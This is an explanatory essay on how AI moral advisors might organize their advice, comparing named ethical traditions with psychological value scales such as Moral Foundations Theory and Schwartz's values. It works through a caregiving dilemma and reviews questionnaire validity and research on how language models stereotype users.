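# Value Dimensions or Named Traditions: How to Organize an AI's Moral Advice

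## Two ways to organize an AI's moral advice

A moral advisor is an AI system that people consult about what they should do. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software for this purpose that would gather the facts of a situation and work out which option best fits the user's own moral criteria. Many people ask a general chatbot instead. For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and narrowed them to about 639,000 from distinct users. In about 6% of those, the user wanted guidance on what to do in their own life. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these conversations, while parenting, ethics and spirituality had separate categories. The researchers filed each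 conversation under its most prominent topic, so a moral problem about a sick parent could count as health.

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center estimates that 27% of American adults online use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. The survey for its *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) covered 1,000 of these users, and 53% said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people.

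An artificial moral advisor leaves the decision with the person. Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, contrast it with an artificial moral agent, which acts on its own judgment. They also cite earlier research that divides the advisor's work into identifying a dilemma, presenting it and resolving it. The argument over traditions and value scales is mostly about how to present the dilemma, in particular which headings a person should see the alternatives under.

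### Why designers need units

An advisor could skip the headings and give a verdict. Many designers do not want that, partly because people disagree about ethics and no one has a method for settling the disagreement. Critics of "moral enhancement", the project of making people morally better by technical means, argue that it must fail because people cannot agree on a single account of right action. Savulescu and Maslen (2015) replied in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* that an AI tailored to each person's own values would escape the objection. According to the more recent *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), training a model to converge on one answer risks privileging some perspectives and excluding others.

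Commercial developers have written similar caution into their rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses the question of whether euthanasia should be legal as an example. The model should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. In another example, a user asks whether to break up with a partner, and the approved reply leaves the choice to the user and offers a question to help them think it through. However, OpenAI wants its models to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. The company revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes it listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters.

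A designer who doesn't want an AI to give a single moral verdict has to specify the alternatives. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three aims. An "Overton-pluralistic" model presents the whole spectrum of reasonable answers, and is named after the Overton window, the range of positions that a public finds acceptable. A "steerable" model faithfully reflects one chosen perspective, and a "distributional" model gives answers in the same proportions as some population. None of these aims defines what counts as a perspective. The designer still has to divide the spectrum into pieces small enough to read, or list the perspectives a model can be steered toward.

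How moral views are divided affects how much attention each one gets. OpenAI asks its models to present the strongest arguments for each position and to give positions attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidential support. Following that rule requires first deciding how many positions there are. If Kantian ethics and utilitarianism count as two positions, secular Western philosophy gets twice the room it would get if they counted as one. How advice is framed also affects what people consider doing. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), drawing on earlier research, notes that an advisor that balances perspectives makes different actions thinkable than one that assigns responsibility.

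### A promise about a care home

Suppose a daughter once promised her father that she would never put him in a care home. He now has dementia. She looks after him herself, and she is losing her job and her health because of it. She asks an AI advisor what to do.

Her problem resembles an example from Jean-Paul Sartre that *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) brings into the debate on AI advice. A young man must choose between fighting in a war and staying with his mother, who lives only for him. Sartre argued that if the young man goes to a priest, he already knows roughly what the priest will say, so he has partly chosen his answer by choosing whom to ask. The daughter has less control because, although she picks the chatbot, someone else has picked the headings that organize her options.

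An AI's moral advice can be organized by tradition or by value dimension. A tradition is a named school of moral thought, philosophical or religious, with its own texts, concepts, ways of arguing and internal disputes. A value dimension is a scale from psychology that measures how much people care about something, such as loyalty or security. The two best-known sets of value dimensions come from Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgment to a few intuitive concerns, and from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who described ten broad goals and later refined them into nineteen.

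An advisor organized by tradition might give the daughter four short arguments. A Confucian would start from filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents, and ask whether paid staff can ever fulfill that duty for her. A Kantian would ask whether she could will that everyone break such promises once they became hard to keep, and would note that she also has duties to herself. A utilitarian would compare how well everyone's life would go under each option and judge the broken promise by its effects. A care ethicist would consider the daughter's relationship with her father, what he needs now, and how long she can keep providing it.

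An advisor that works by value dimension might set out four of Schwartz's values instead. Dependability, being someone her family can rely on, seems to favor keeping the promise. So does tradition, if her family has always looked after its old people at home. (Schwartz's "tradition" means respect for the customs of one's family, culture or religion, not a school of thought.) Self-direction, the freedom to choose her own course, favors getting her working life back. Security favors protecting her health and income, and perhaps also a place where her father cannot wander out at night. The advisor would then ask her to consider how much each value matters to her.

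The daughter can follow the list of values without knowing any philosophy. Giubilini and Savulescu similarly observed that few users think of themselves as utilitarian or Kantian, and that some do not know what the words mean. However, the list offers little argument. She learns that dependability is at stake, but not why she is still bound by a promise to a man who may no longer remember it. A Kantian and a utilitarian would begin to disagree on that question.

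Some proposals include both approaches. Giubilini and Savulescu imagined an advisor that gives different weights to different criteria, and in the same paper imagined Catholic and utilitarian versions, each programmed with the help of experts. Other proposals organize advice by tradition. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) proposes several AI conversation partners, each trained in a different wisdom tradition.

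### Profiles and weights

A value profile is the list of scores that a person, group or model receives on a set of value dimensions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, built value profiles from a 57-item questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and the respondent rates from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. The researchers averaged the ratings for each of Schwartz's nineteen values, then adjusted each score for the respondent's overall average. A positive score therefore means that the respondent cares more about that value than about values in general.

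A value weighting is a rule for judging options. It scores how far an option serves each value, multiplies each score by the importance of that value, and adds up the results:

V(option) = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

Here each w is the importance of a value and each s is how far the option serves it. With invented numbers, the daughter's choice might look like this:

| Value | Importance to her | Caring for him at home | Care home |
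|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Self-direction | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Security | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 85 | 77 |

Home care wins, but if she gave security a weight of 6 instead of 4, the care home would win by 93 to 91. The scores in the other columns matter just as much, and they depend on moral judgments that no questionnaire about the daughter can settle. The care home gets a 4 for dependability because the table counts a broken promise as a serious failure to be dependable. Someone could argue that a dependable daughter makes sure her father is safe and well looked after, whoever provides the care. If that 4 were raised to an 8, the care home would win by 97 to 85 without any change in her priorities.

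Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, give a similar example in which one concern can support opposite decisions. A parent who puts family first might turn down a promotion to spend time with the children, or take it to provide for them with the higher pay. The parent might also turn it down for a reason that has little to do with family, such as staying free for a bigger offer later.

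A system can use a profile without using a value weighting. Poole and Jahanbakhsh have a model rate each value's relevance to the user's question as 0, 0.5 or 1, then multiply that rating by the user's profile score for that value. The advisor's reply stresses the two values with the highest products, which for the daughter might be dependability and security. The calculation selects the values to stress but does not rank the options.

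A system can also add up moral scores without using psychological scales. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes one system that produces short recommendations from several ethical viewpoints, and another that scores every possible action from five fixed moral perspectives and then combines the scores. A designer therefore decides separately which units to use and whether to total them, so an objection to totals is not by itself an objection to value dimensions.

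### Three uses of value dimensions

Researchers put value dimensions to three different uses, and writing on AI and values often runs them together.

Value dimensions can describe the user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh turn questionnaire answers into nineteen scores. Park and colleagues use a shorter, 21-item questionnaire to work out which of two options a participant's values favor. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes this sort of personalization as steering, which means making a model express chosen values by prompting it, altering its internal activations or training it further.

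Value dimensions can also describe the model that gives the advice. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) asked models for advice on dilemmas that each bear on one moral foundation, such as authority. It then counted how often a model either recommended the action that fits the foundation or advised against an action that conflicts with it. A high share on the authority dilemmas means that the model's advice leans toward authority. The model can give such advice without using the word "authority".

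Finally, values can structure the advice itself, as they did in the list for the daughter. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) comes close to this. It compared models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgments where most people agreed, but missed the range of opinion where people were divided. To address this, the paper proposes a prompting technique that encourages the model to consider a wider range of values.

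Evidence that supports one use gives little support to the others. If Schwartz's questionnaire predicts how people behave, that is a reason to trust it as a description of the daughter, but she might still find "self-direction" a useless heading when deciding about her father. If a model's questionnaire answers turn out to have little to do with the advice it gives, researchers should stop describing models that way, but the headings would be no less useful. A single system can also combine uses. Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe the user first and then let the description shape the advice, so their method needs evidence for both uses.

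### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about what the scales measure. A questionnaire can record that the daughter sees herself in descriptions of reliable people. An advisor also needs to know whether she thinks being reliable means living with her father or visiting him every day, and it is less clear that a questionnaire captures this.

Another question is whether value weights can capture a tradition. A Confucian answer might, for practical purposes, amount to a high weight on dependability and respect for custom. If so, a designer could drop the tradition names, keep the weights and lose little. Defenders of traditions think much would be lost, including the explanation of why children owe their parents anything.

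People also disagree about how much authority a person's value profile should have. Suppose the daughter's profile ranks security well above dependability. Giubilini and Savulescu would have an advisor give conditional advice, telling her what she ought to do if these are her principles. But she may regard her concern for security as a weakness to overcome for her father's sake. Liu and colleagues add that people's values change with time and context, so the profile may be out of date by the time she needs it.

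What helps people is a separate, empirical question. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some scholars think advisors should prompt reflection rather than act as arbiters. By that standard, the advice works if the daughter notices something she had missed or can better explain her decision to her family and herself. A designer could believe that no set of weights will ever capture Confucian ethics and still give her the list of values, because she is exhausted and will read it.

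## What Moral Foundations Theory and Schwartz's value theory measure

Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) and Schwartz's theory of basic values began with different questions. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed MFT to explain why people in different cultures condemn different things, and why they still agree as often as they do. Schwartz wanted to know which broad goals, moral or not, guide people's lives. Both theories describe people. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) calls the project "descriptive, not normative" and says it is not trying to settle who is morally right. A designer therefore needs some further reason to use the foundations as headings for advice.

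### Where the moral foundations came from

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern psychology of morality in the 1960s, thought moral development was the growth of a child's understanding of justice. Carol Gilligan objected that this left out an ethic of care, which does not follow from justice, and Kohlberg eventually accepted the point. Both took morality to be about how individuals should treat each other. Richard Shweder thought this picture fitted secular Western societies better than the rest of the world. After research in Bhubaneswar, India, he proposed that people talk about morality in one or more of three languages. The ethic of autonomy is about harm, rights and justice, the ethic of community is about duty, respect and loyalty, and the ethic of divinity is about purity, sanctity and sin. For example, Shweder and his colleagues found that Brahmins in India thought it immoral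 for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this broke the rules about the pollution that death brings.

Haidt had worked with Shweder and with Alan Fiske, who argued that moral judgment draws on four models of social relationships. Shweder's and Fiske's schemes did not merge neatly, so Haidt and Craig Joseph, who was studying how ideas of virtue vary between cultures, reviewed a wider set of theories, including an early version of Schwartz's. They looked for concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and that evolutionary theory could already explain. They compared these concerns to taste receptors. Cuisines differ enormously, but they all have to please tongues with the same few receptors.

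The 2004 version of Moral Foundations Theory had five foundations. According to the theory, care grew out of the need to protect children, and fairness out of the benefits of two-way partnerships. Loyalty helped people form coalitions, and authority helped them get along within hierarchies. Purity, which Graham and colleagues call sanctity, began as a way of avoiding disease. Each concern now responds to more than it first did. A parent's alarm at a suffering child extends to baby seals and cartoon characters, and disgust at waste or sickness can extend to other people's sex lives.

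Graham and colleagues summarize the theory in four claims, and say that psychologists would have to abandon it if any of them turned out to be false:

- Evolution has written a "first draft" of the moral mind, so people learn some moral lessons more easily than others. The authors compare this to young monkeys, which learned to fear a toy snake after watching a frightened adult once, but did not learn to fear flowers in the same way.
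- Culture edits the draft. A girl in a traditional Hindu household, who bows to elders and gods from early childhood, develops a sense of hierarchy that a girl in a secular American home may never acquire.
- Moral judgments are mostly quick intuitions, and people reason afterward, largely to justify themselves to others.
- There are several foundations, because our ancestors faced several recurring social problems.

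Moral Foundations Theory does not limit the number of foundations to five. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) repeats the theory's criteria for adding others. People must commonly raise the concern when they judge the behavior of third parties, and must react to violations with automatic feeling. The concern must be widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal. There must be evidence that people are innately prepared to learn it, and a sound evolutionary explanation must already exist. A concern does not have to be justified to meet these criteria, so a widespread, early-developing prejudice with a good evolutionary explanation might qualify.

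### From five foundations to six

The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 items in two formats. In half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One fairness item is "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others". In the other half, they rate their agreement with moral statements. One purity item is that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody gets hurt. Researchers have used the MFQ in hundreds of studies. Its best-known result is that American liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity.

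The Moral Foundations Questionnaire worked less well outside the English-speaking West. Comparing two countries' averages only makes sense if a questionnaire has measurement invariance. This requires that the same items go together in both countries, that each item tracks its foundation about equally closely, and that two people who care equally about purity, for example, give similar answers wherever they live. Atari and colleagues cite earlier research in which all of these conditions failed between Iran and the United States. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that the five-factor model did not converge in a study of 27 countries, which means that the software could not find a stable solution with five separate foundations. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* describes a similar problem among 1,496 students who took a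 Dutch short form. Five foundations were too many for the data, and purity and fairness correlated very highly.

The individual scales were also noisy. Psychologists measure a scale's internal consistency, or how consistently each person answers items on the same topic, with a coefficient that usually runs from 0 to 1. They conventionally want at least 0.7. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) cites values for the original MFQ that range from 0.24 for loyalty to 0.69 for fairness.

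Some of this came from the questionnaire, not the theory. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analyzed five samples totaling 464,229 people and found that the model fitted much better once they allowed for the questionnaire's two item formats. People apparently differ in how they answer "how relevant is this?" questions, regardless of topic.

Atari and colleagues therefore dropped the relevance format and wrote new items. They started with 116 candidates, tried them on people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and cut the list to 50. They then surveyed 3,902 people in 19 more countries, with about 205 in each, and kept 36 items. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. The main change of theory was to split fairness into equality and proportionality, because some people think fairness means equal shares and others think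 it means getting what you have earned. The result, the MFQ-2, has six foundations:

| Foundation | What the intuitions are about | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical and emotional damage to others | "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain." |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." |
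| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country." |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and defense of traditions | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." |
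| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." |

Later papers sometimes get this list wrong. Even *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025), which tests the questionnaire in Ghana, has "fairness" in some passages where it should have "equality". When both "fairness" and "proportionality" appear among the six foundations, readers can take "fairness" to mean equality.

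The MFQ-2's items are narrower than the names of its foundations suggest. All six equality items are about money, resources or rewards, so someone who strongly believes in equal rights but sees nothing wrong with unequal pay would get a low equality score. The three loyalty items that track their foundation most closely all mention the respondent's country. The item closest to the daughter's situation in the care home example is about obedience to parents, and it belongs to authority. No item is about keeping a promise. Her MFQ-2 profile could be accurate and still contain almost nothing about what is troubling her.

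### How the MFQ-2 has performed

Atari and colleagues found that the six foundations fitted the data in all 19 countries. Internal consistency, which they measured with a slightly different coefficient, ranged from 0.73 to 0.95. Equality and proportionality were largely separate, with an average correlation of 0.21. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.) In Belgium the correlation was about zero, so knowing whether a respondent wanted equal incomes did not help predict whether they wanted hard work rewarded. In the United Arab Emirates it was 0.47.

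The researchers tested whether countries' averages are comparable by counting how often an item attracted more or less agreement in some country than its foundation would predict. The accepted limit is 25% of cases. Care had the lowest rate, at 5.3%, while loyalty passed narrowly at 24.6% and purity failed at 39.5%. The worst purity item, which compares the human body to a temple, tracked authority more closely than purity. This failure matters because countries seem to differ most on purity. Purity scores rise with a country's cultural distance from the United States, but some of that pattern may come from the wording of the items.

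The results also cast doubt on a grouping MFT researchers often use, in which care and fairness are "individualizing" foundations that protect individuals and the rest are "binding" foundations that hold groups together. Atari and colleagues found two separate clusters in only three of the 19 countries (Ireland, New Zealand and Peru), and in Peru the clusters did not match the theory. Wild and colleagues tested the grouping on 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana, who answered in English. Their data supported the six foundations but only weakly supported the two larger groups. An advisor that sorts people into "individualizers" and "binders" would be relying on a pattern found mainly among Americans and other English speakers.

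Other teams have mostly confirmed the six foundations. Wild and colleagues cite a Turkish study that supports them, and a study in the United States and United Kingdom that also supports them but splits loyalty into loyalty to one's group and to one's nation. That split makes sense because many of the loyalty items are about countries. Musa and colleagues list Poland and Italy among the places where the questionnaire has recently been validated, and have published a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people. The MFQ-2 is clearly better than its predecessor, but it has a short track record.

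The MFQ-2 also predicts people's attitudes and personality somewhat better than the original questionnaire. Across 30 measures, Atari and colleagues found that it explained 37% of the differences between respondents on average, compared with 30% for the original. However, almost all of these measures were questionnaires too, and some overlap heavily with the foundations, so people who value obedience on one form would be expected to value it on another. These figures do not show how well the scores predict behavior, such as what someone will do about a sick parent.

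### Is it all harm, or all cooperation?

Critics of MFT accept that people moralize different things but dispute the list. The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues argue that all moral judgment is about harm. They say people judge an act wrong when they see one party hurting another, and tend to perceive a victim even when there is no obvious one. Purity would then be a kind of perceived harm, not a separate foundation. A Brahmin who condemns getting a haircut after a father's funeral might believe that it hurts the father's soul.

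Atari and colleagues reply that single-foundation theories have little to recommend them except simplicity, that no one has explained why humans should have only one morality, and that Western researchers developed these theories in Western populations. In their data, care scores correlate at 0.63 with empathic concern, a measure of sympathy for people in trouble, while purity scores correlate with it at −0.20. If both scales measured one general sensitivity to harm, these correlations should have the same sign.

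This does not quite refute Gray, because people could share a single concern about harm and still disagree about what is harmful. One person might worry about poverty and another about sexual license. The MFQ-2 measures whether someone values chastity but not why, and for an advisor the reason can matter more than the score. A person who avoids something because they think it hurts others may change their mind on learning that it doesn't, while someone who finds it degrading in itself probably won't.

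Oliver Scott Curry instead treats morality as a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Game theory, the mathematics of how people's choices affect one another, distinguishes several such problems. For instance, relatives have reasons to help each other, and rivals need ways to settle disputes without a fight. Curry and his colleagues derive seven moral domains from these problems: family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property. Atari and colleagues call this work interesting but object that it leaves out purity, which matters a great deal in many non-Western societies. They say that, on current evidence, their own six foundations are the most economical model that covers the moral domain.

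Curry's list has one obvious advantage for the daughter: it gives family duties their own heading, whereas MFT scatters them among care, loyalty and authority. But a family that believes a dying person must stay in a ritually pure home would find nothing in Curry's list that quite fits. Each list misses concerns that the other covers, and MFT researchers admit that theirs may be incomplete. The additions they have considered include liberty, honor, honesty and ownership. A designer who adopts six headings is therefore using a list that researchers still dispute.

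### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz started with what people need in order to survive: to meet their biological needs, to coordinate with others, and to keep their groups going. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021), he describes values as the goals that people form in response to these needs. Since everyone has the needs, people in every culture should recognize the values. Schwartz (2012), working with a large international team, later subdivided six of the original ten:

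| Group | Basic value and its goal | Values in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people close to you | Dependability, caring |
| | Universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature | Tolerance, concern, nature |
| Conservation | Conformity: not upsetting others or breaking norms | Interpersonal conformity, rules |
| | Tradition: respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition |
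| | Security: safety and stability | Societal security, personal security |
| Self-enhancement | Power: control over people and resources | Resources, dominance |
| | Achievement: success by social standards | Achievement |
| Openness to change | Hedonism: pleasure | Hedonism |
| | Stimulation: excitement and novelty | Stimulation |
| | Self-direction: independent thought and action | Action, thought |

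The other two refined values are humility, which lies between conservation and self-transcendence, and face, the wish to protect one's public image, which lies between conservation and self-enhancement. Hedonism is also borderline, since it partly overlaps with self-enhancement.

The distinctive claim of Schwartz's theory is that values form a circle, in the order power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. A person can usually pursue neighboring values with the same action, while pursuing one value tends to get in the way of those on the opposite side. Schwartz (2022) describes the conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism as nearly universal. The circle is continuous, like a color wheel, so researchers can divide it into four, ten or nineteen parts depending on how much detail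 they need. The number of values is therefore partly a matter of convenience, but MFT researchers don't think of foundations that way.

If Schwartz's circle of values is right, anything related to one value should be related to the others in a pattern that follows their order around the circle. For example, religious people tend to give tradition high priority. The link with religiosity weakens as one moves away from tradition in either direction, then usually turns negative, and is lowest at hedonism.

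The circle describes which values people tend to prioritize together, but a particular dilemma may not follow that pattern. In the daughter's case, dependability and tradition, which are neighbors on the circle, both favored keeping her promise, as the circle would suggest. But self-direction and security both favored the care home, even though they are on opposite sides of the circle. An advisor that used the circle to work out which of her values were in conflict would have wrongly concluded that those two were.

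### How a profile is scored

In Schwartz's first survey, people rated abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth". Not everyone thinks about their values so abstractly, so in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) respondents compare themselves with descriptions of people, as in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study. One item for hedonism is "It is important to her to have a good time". The 57-item version has three items for each of the nineteen values.

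Psychologists use the term "centering" for the scoring step that subtracts a respondent's overall average. Suppose that there were only four values, and that the daughter and her brother had these ratings:

| Value | Daughter's rating | Brother's rating | Daughter, centered | Brother, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | 6 | 5 | +1 | +2 |
| Tradition | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Self-direction | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
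| Personal security | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The daughter rates dependability higher than her brother does, but it stands out more among his values than among hers. She scores −1 for self-direction because she rated everything else higher, though she still said that independence was moderately like her. Centered scores measure a person's priorities rather than how much the person cares. They always add up to zero, so nobody can score high on everything.

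*Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) discusses Schwartz's two reasons for centering. Some people rate everything highly, and subtracting each person's average rating corrects for this. Schwartz also argues that behavior depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure their relative importance. But as *On the relative importance of personal values* points out, people rate each value on its own rather than comparing values directly, and researchers work out the priorities afterward.

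Borg and Bardi think that centering can remove a real difference between people, since someone who gives every value a low rating may simply not be guided much by values. In five samples, they also found that people's average ratings were almost identical to the largest single pattern of difference in the data, which accounted for between 27% and 46% of the variation. Centering can also change conclusions. In a review of 60 studies that they cite, the correlation between valuing power and being agreeable was −0.25 with the original ratings and −0.57 with centered ones.

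The choice can change the advice if an advisor uses a profile as a set of weights. In the earlier example of the daughter's decision, the care home won by 93 to 91 when she gave dependability a weight of 5, tradition 3, self-direction 2 and security 6. Those weights average 4, so centering turns them into 1, −1, −2 and 2. With the same scores for each option, looking after her father at home now wins by 3 to 1, even though her priorities have not changed. Centering reduces each option's total by the average weight times the sum of that option's scores, and the care home had the slightly higher sum. It also gives self-direction a negative weight, so an option loses points for giving her more freedom. Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centered scores and which should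 not, and a designer who wants to use the scores as weights also has to decide whether to center them.

MFQ-2 scores are plain averages with nothing subtracted, so an MFQ-2 profile can't be compared directly with a PVQ profile. In the data from Atari and colleagues, Egypt has the highest average for care of the 19 countries, at 4.38, and Japan has the lowest, at 3.03. But Japanese respondents gave low ratings to nearly everything. Japan's care score is 0.30 above its own average across the six foundations, while Egypt's is 0.20 above. The Japanese respondents may care less about suffering than the Egyptians, or they may be more reluctant to say on a survey that a statement describes them extremely well. These scores alone are not enough to tell which.

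### How well the circle holds up

According to *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), findings from 82 countries support the theory. Individuals differ substantially in their priorities, but the average ranking of the values is similar in most societies. The evidence for Schwartz's theory is much broader than the evidence for the MFQ-2.

Researchers usually test the circle by having a computer draw a map that places items close together if people tend to rate them alike. They then check whether the items for each value occupy their own region, in the expected order. Schwartz reports that with the 57-item PVQ, all ten values were distinct in 80% of 90 samples, and all nineteen were distinct in 65%. When the test failed, it was often because the items for two neighboring values shared a region, which matters less because the theory expects neighbors to blend.

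A 21-item version separated all ten values in 79% of 71 samples, a result similar to the longer version's, but those samples came from the European Social Survey, with more than 1,000 people each in relatively developed countries. Most samples for the longer version had 150 to 300 people and came from all over the world. Schwartz notes that large samples and richer countries both make the values easier to tell apart.

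A questionnaire that describes a population well may still measure an individual imprecisely. The average internal consistency of the ten scales is 0.57 in the short version, well below the usual standard, and 0.77 in the long one. For the nineteen narrower values it averages 0.72, but the weakest scale has only 0.48. Park and colleagues used a short questionnaire, so they had noisier information about each participant than Poole and Jahanbakhsh did. An advisor that stresses someone's top two values could easily pick a different pair if the person retook the short survey a week later.

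Schwartz also deliberately leaves out context. His theory covers goals that people hold across situations, and he acknowledges that their priorities at work or with family may differ from their general ones. Researchers can change the instructions to ask about a particular setting. An advisor could likewise ask the daughter about her values as a carer, but it would then need a new questionnaire for each part of her life.

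### How the two scales relate

Atari and colleagues gave both the MFQ-2 and parts of Schwartz's original survey to some of the participants in their final study, most of whom were American. The two surveys overlapped most on the conservative side of Schwartz's circle of values. Items on tradition, obedience and social order correlated at 0.76 with the authority foundation, 0.71 with loyalty and 0.68 with purity. Care correlated at 0.50 with benevolence.

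Other pairs that sound alike match poorly. Schwartz's items on social justice and equality correlated at only 0.29 with the equality foundation but at 0.51 with care, probably because the MFQ-2's equality items focus so heavily on income. People who value success scored higher on proportionality, as the researchers expected, but the correlation was only 0.22, and success was more closely related to authority, at 0.42. A designer cannot convert a profile on one scale into a profile on the other by matching the labels.

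Schwartz's list also covers more than morality. People want power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation, but few would call them moral principles, though they might still belong in moral advice. MFT has no foundation for any of them, or for self-direction. The daughter would therefore see her wish for her own working life as one of the things at stake if the advice used Schwartz's values. The six foundations could include that wish only as a kind of harm to herself, under care, alongside the harm her father might suffer if she broke her promise.

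## The case for building advice on value dimensions

The argument for value dimensions is that an advisor can learn more about the person asking from their scores on a list of six foundations or nineteen values than from the name of a tradition, and that outsiders can check how the advisor used those scores. A designer can accept this argument without believing that either list covers all of morality.

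### Describing a person instead of a group

Suppose the daughter mentions that her family is Chinese. An advisor organized by tradition might put the Confucian argument first, assuming it will mean the most to her. It may, but she might also be a Baptist, or have disagreed with her father about filial piety for thirty years.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how language models use this kind of group information. They had seven models answer 55 World Values Survey questions on behalf of each of 1,000 people who had taken the survey. In one condition, the models were given no information about the person. In another, they were given the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. For five of the seven models, these details brought the answers closer to the person's own. With GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose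 from 0.584 to 0.613.

The researchers then checked how often a model's answers for a person were closer to the typical answers of that person's group than the person's own answers were. Answers from another random member of the group are closer about half the time. GPT-5.1's answers were closer for 81% of people. One smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, became less accurate when given demographic details, but its answers were still closer for 69% of people. A model can improve its average score by giving everyone the answer typical of people like them, even if that answer is wrong for many of them.

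Zhong and colleagues studied demographic labels, not traditions, but the label "Confucian" could have the same effect if a model uses it to guess what the daughter thinks. The risk is smaller if the advisor offers the Confucian argument as one of several and doesn't assume that she accepts it.

Models may even predict a group's opinions better from a value profile than from the group's name. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of a collection of American opinion data, then had three models predict each group's most common answers. Accuracy averaged 56% to 59% with the profiles and 51% to 57% with only the group's name. For religious groups, one model's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4%, but for regions of the country, the profiles made two of the three models less accurate.

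Adding values to a demographic description might not solve the problem, however. In a preliminary test, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 value statements derived from the survey along with the demographic details, and the share of people it moved toward their group rose from 81% to 93%. The share fell to 32% when the model instead read a simulated chat in which the person asked for career or investment advice, with no demographic profile. In a smaller test, real conversations (80 in total) also lowered the share for most of the models. These results support learning about the individual, but an advisor could do that by letting the daughter talk, without giving her a questionnaire.

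### People without a school

Few people get their moral guidance mainly from philosophy. In the 2014 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Sources of guidance on right and wrong*, 45% of American adults said they looked mostly to common sense, 33% to religion, 11% to philosophy or reason, and 9% to science. These figures fit Giubilini and Savulescu's remark that few users think of themselves as Kantian or utilitarian.

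Members of a tradition also differ from one another. Among the 7,202 Catholics in the survey, 48% looked mostly to common sense and 30% to religion, while 60% of evangelical Protestants looked mostly to religion. A designer could reasonably use a "Catholic" heading for the Church's teaching, whether or not most Catholics consult it, but then knowing that the daughter is Catholic does little to help the advisor predict which argument will convince her.

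Common sense may itself come from a tradition, though. If the daughter finds it obvious that children look after their parents, she may have absorbed that idea from one she has never studied. People who rely on common sense may also want arguments. Beliefnet reports that in a February 2025 Pew survey of American adults, 93% said practical experience and common sense were important in moral decisions, and 92% said the same of logic and reason. If users don't follow a school, that is a good reason not to sort them by school, but a weaker reason to withhold the schools' ideas and arguments.

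### Checking the balance

With a fixed list of values, an auditor can count how often an advisor mentions each one. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports such a count for dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had a model rewrite the posts so they no longer resembled the forum, then discarded most of them because other models might have memorized the originals. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, each with a written explanation.

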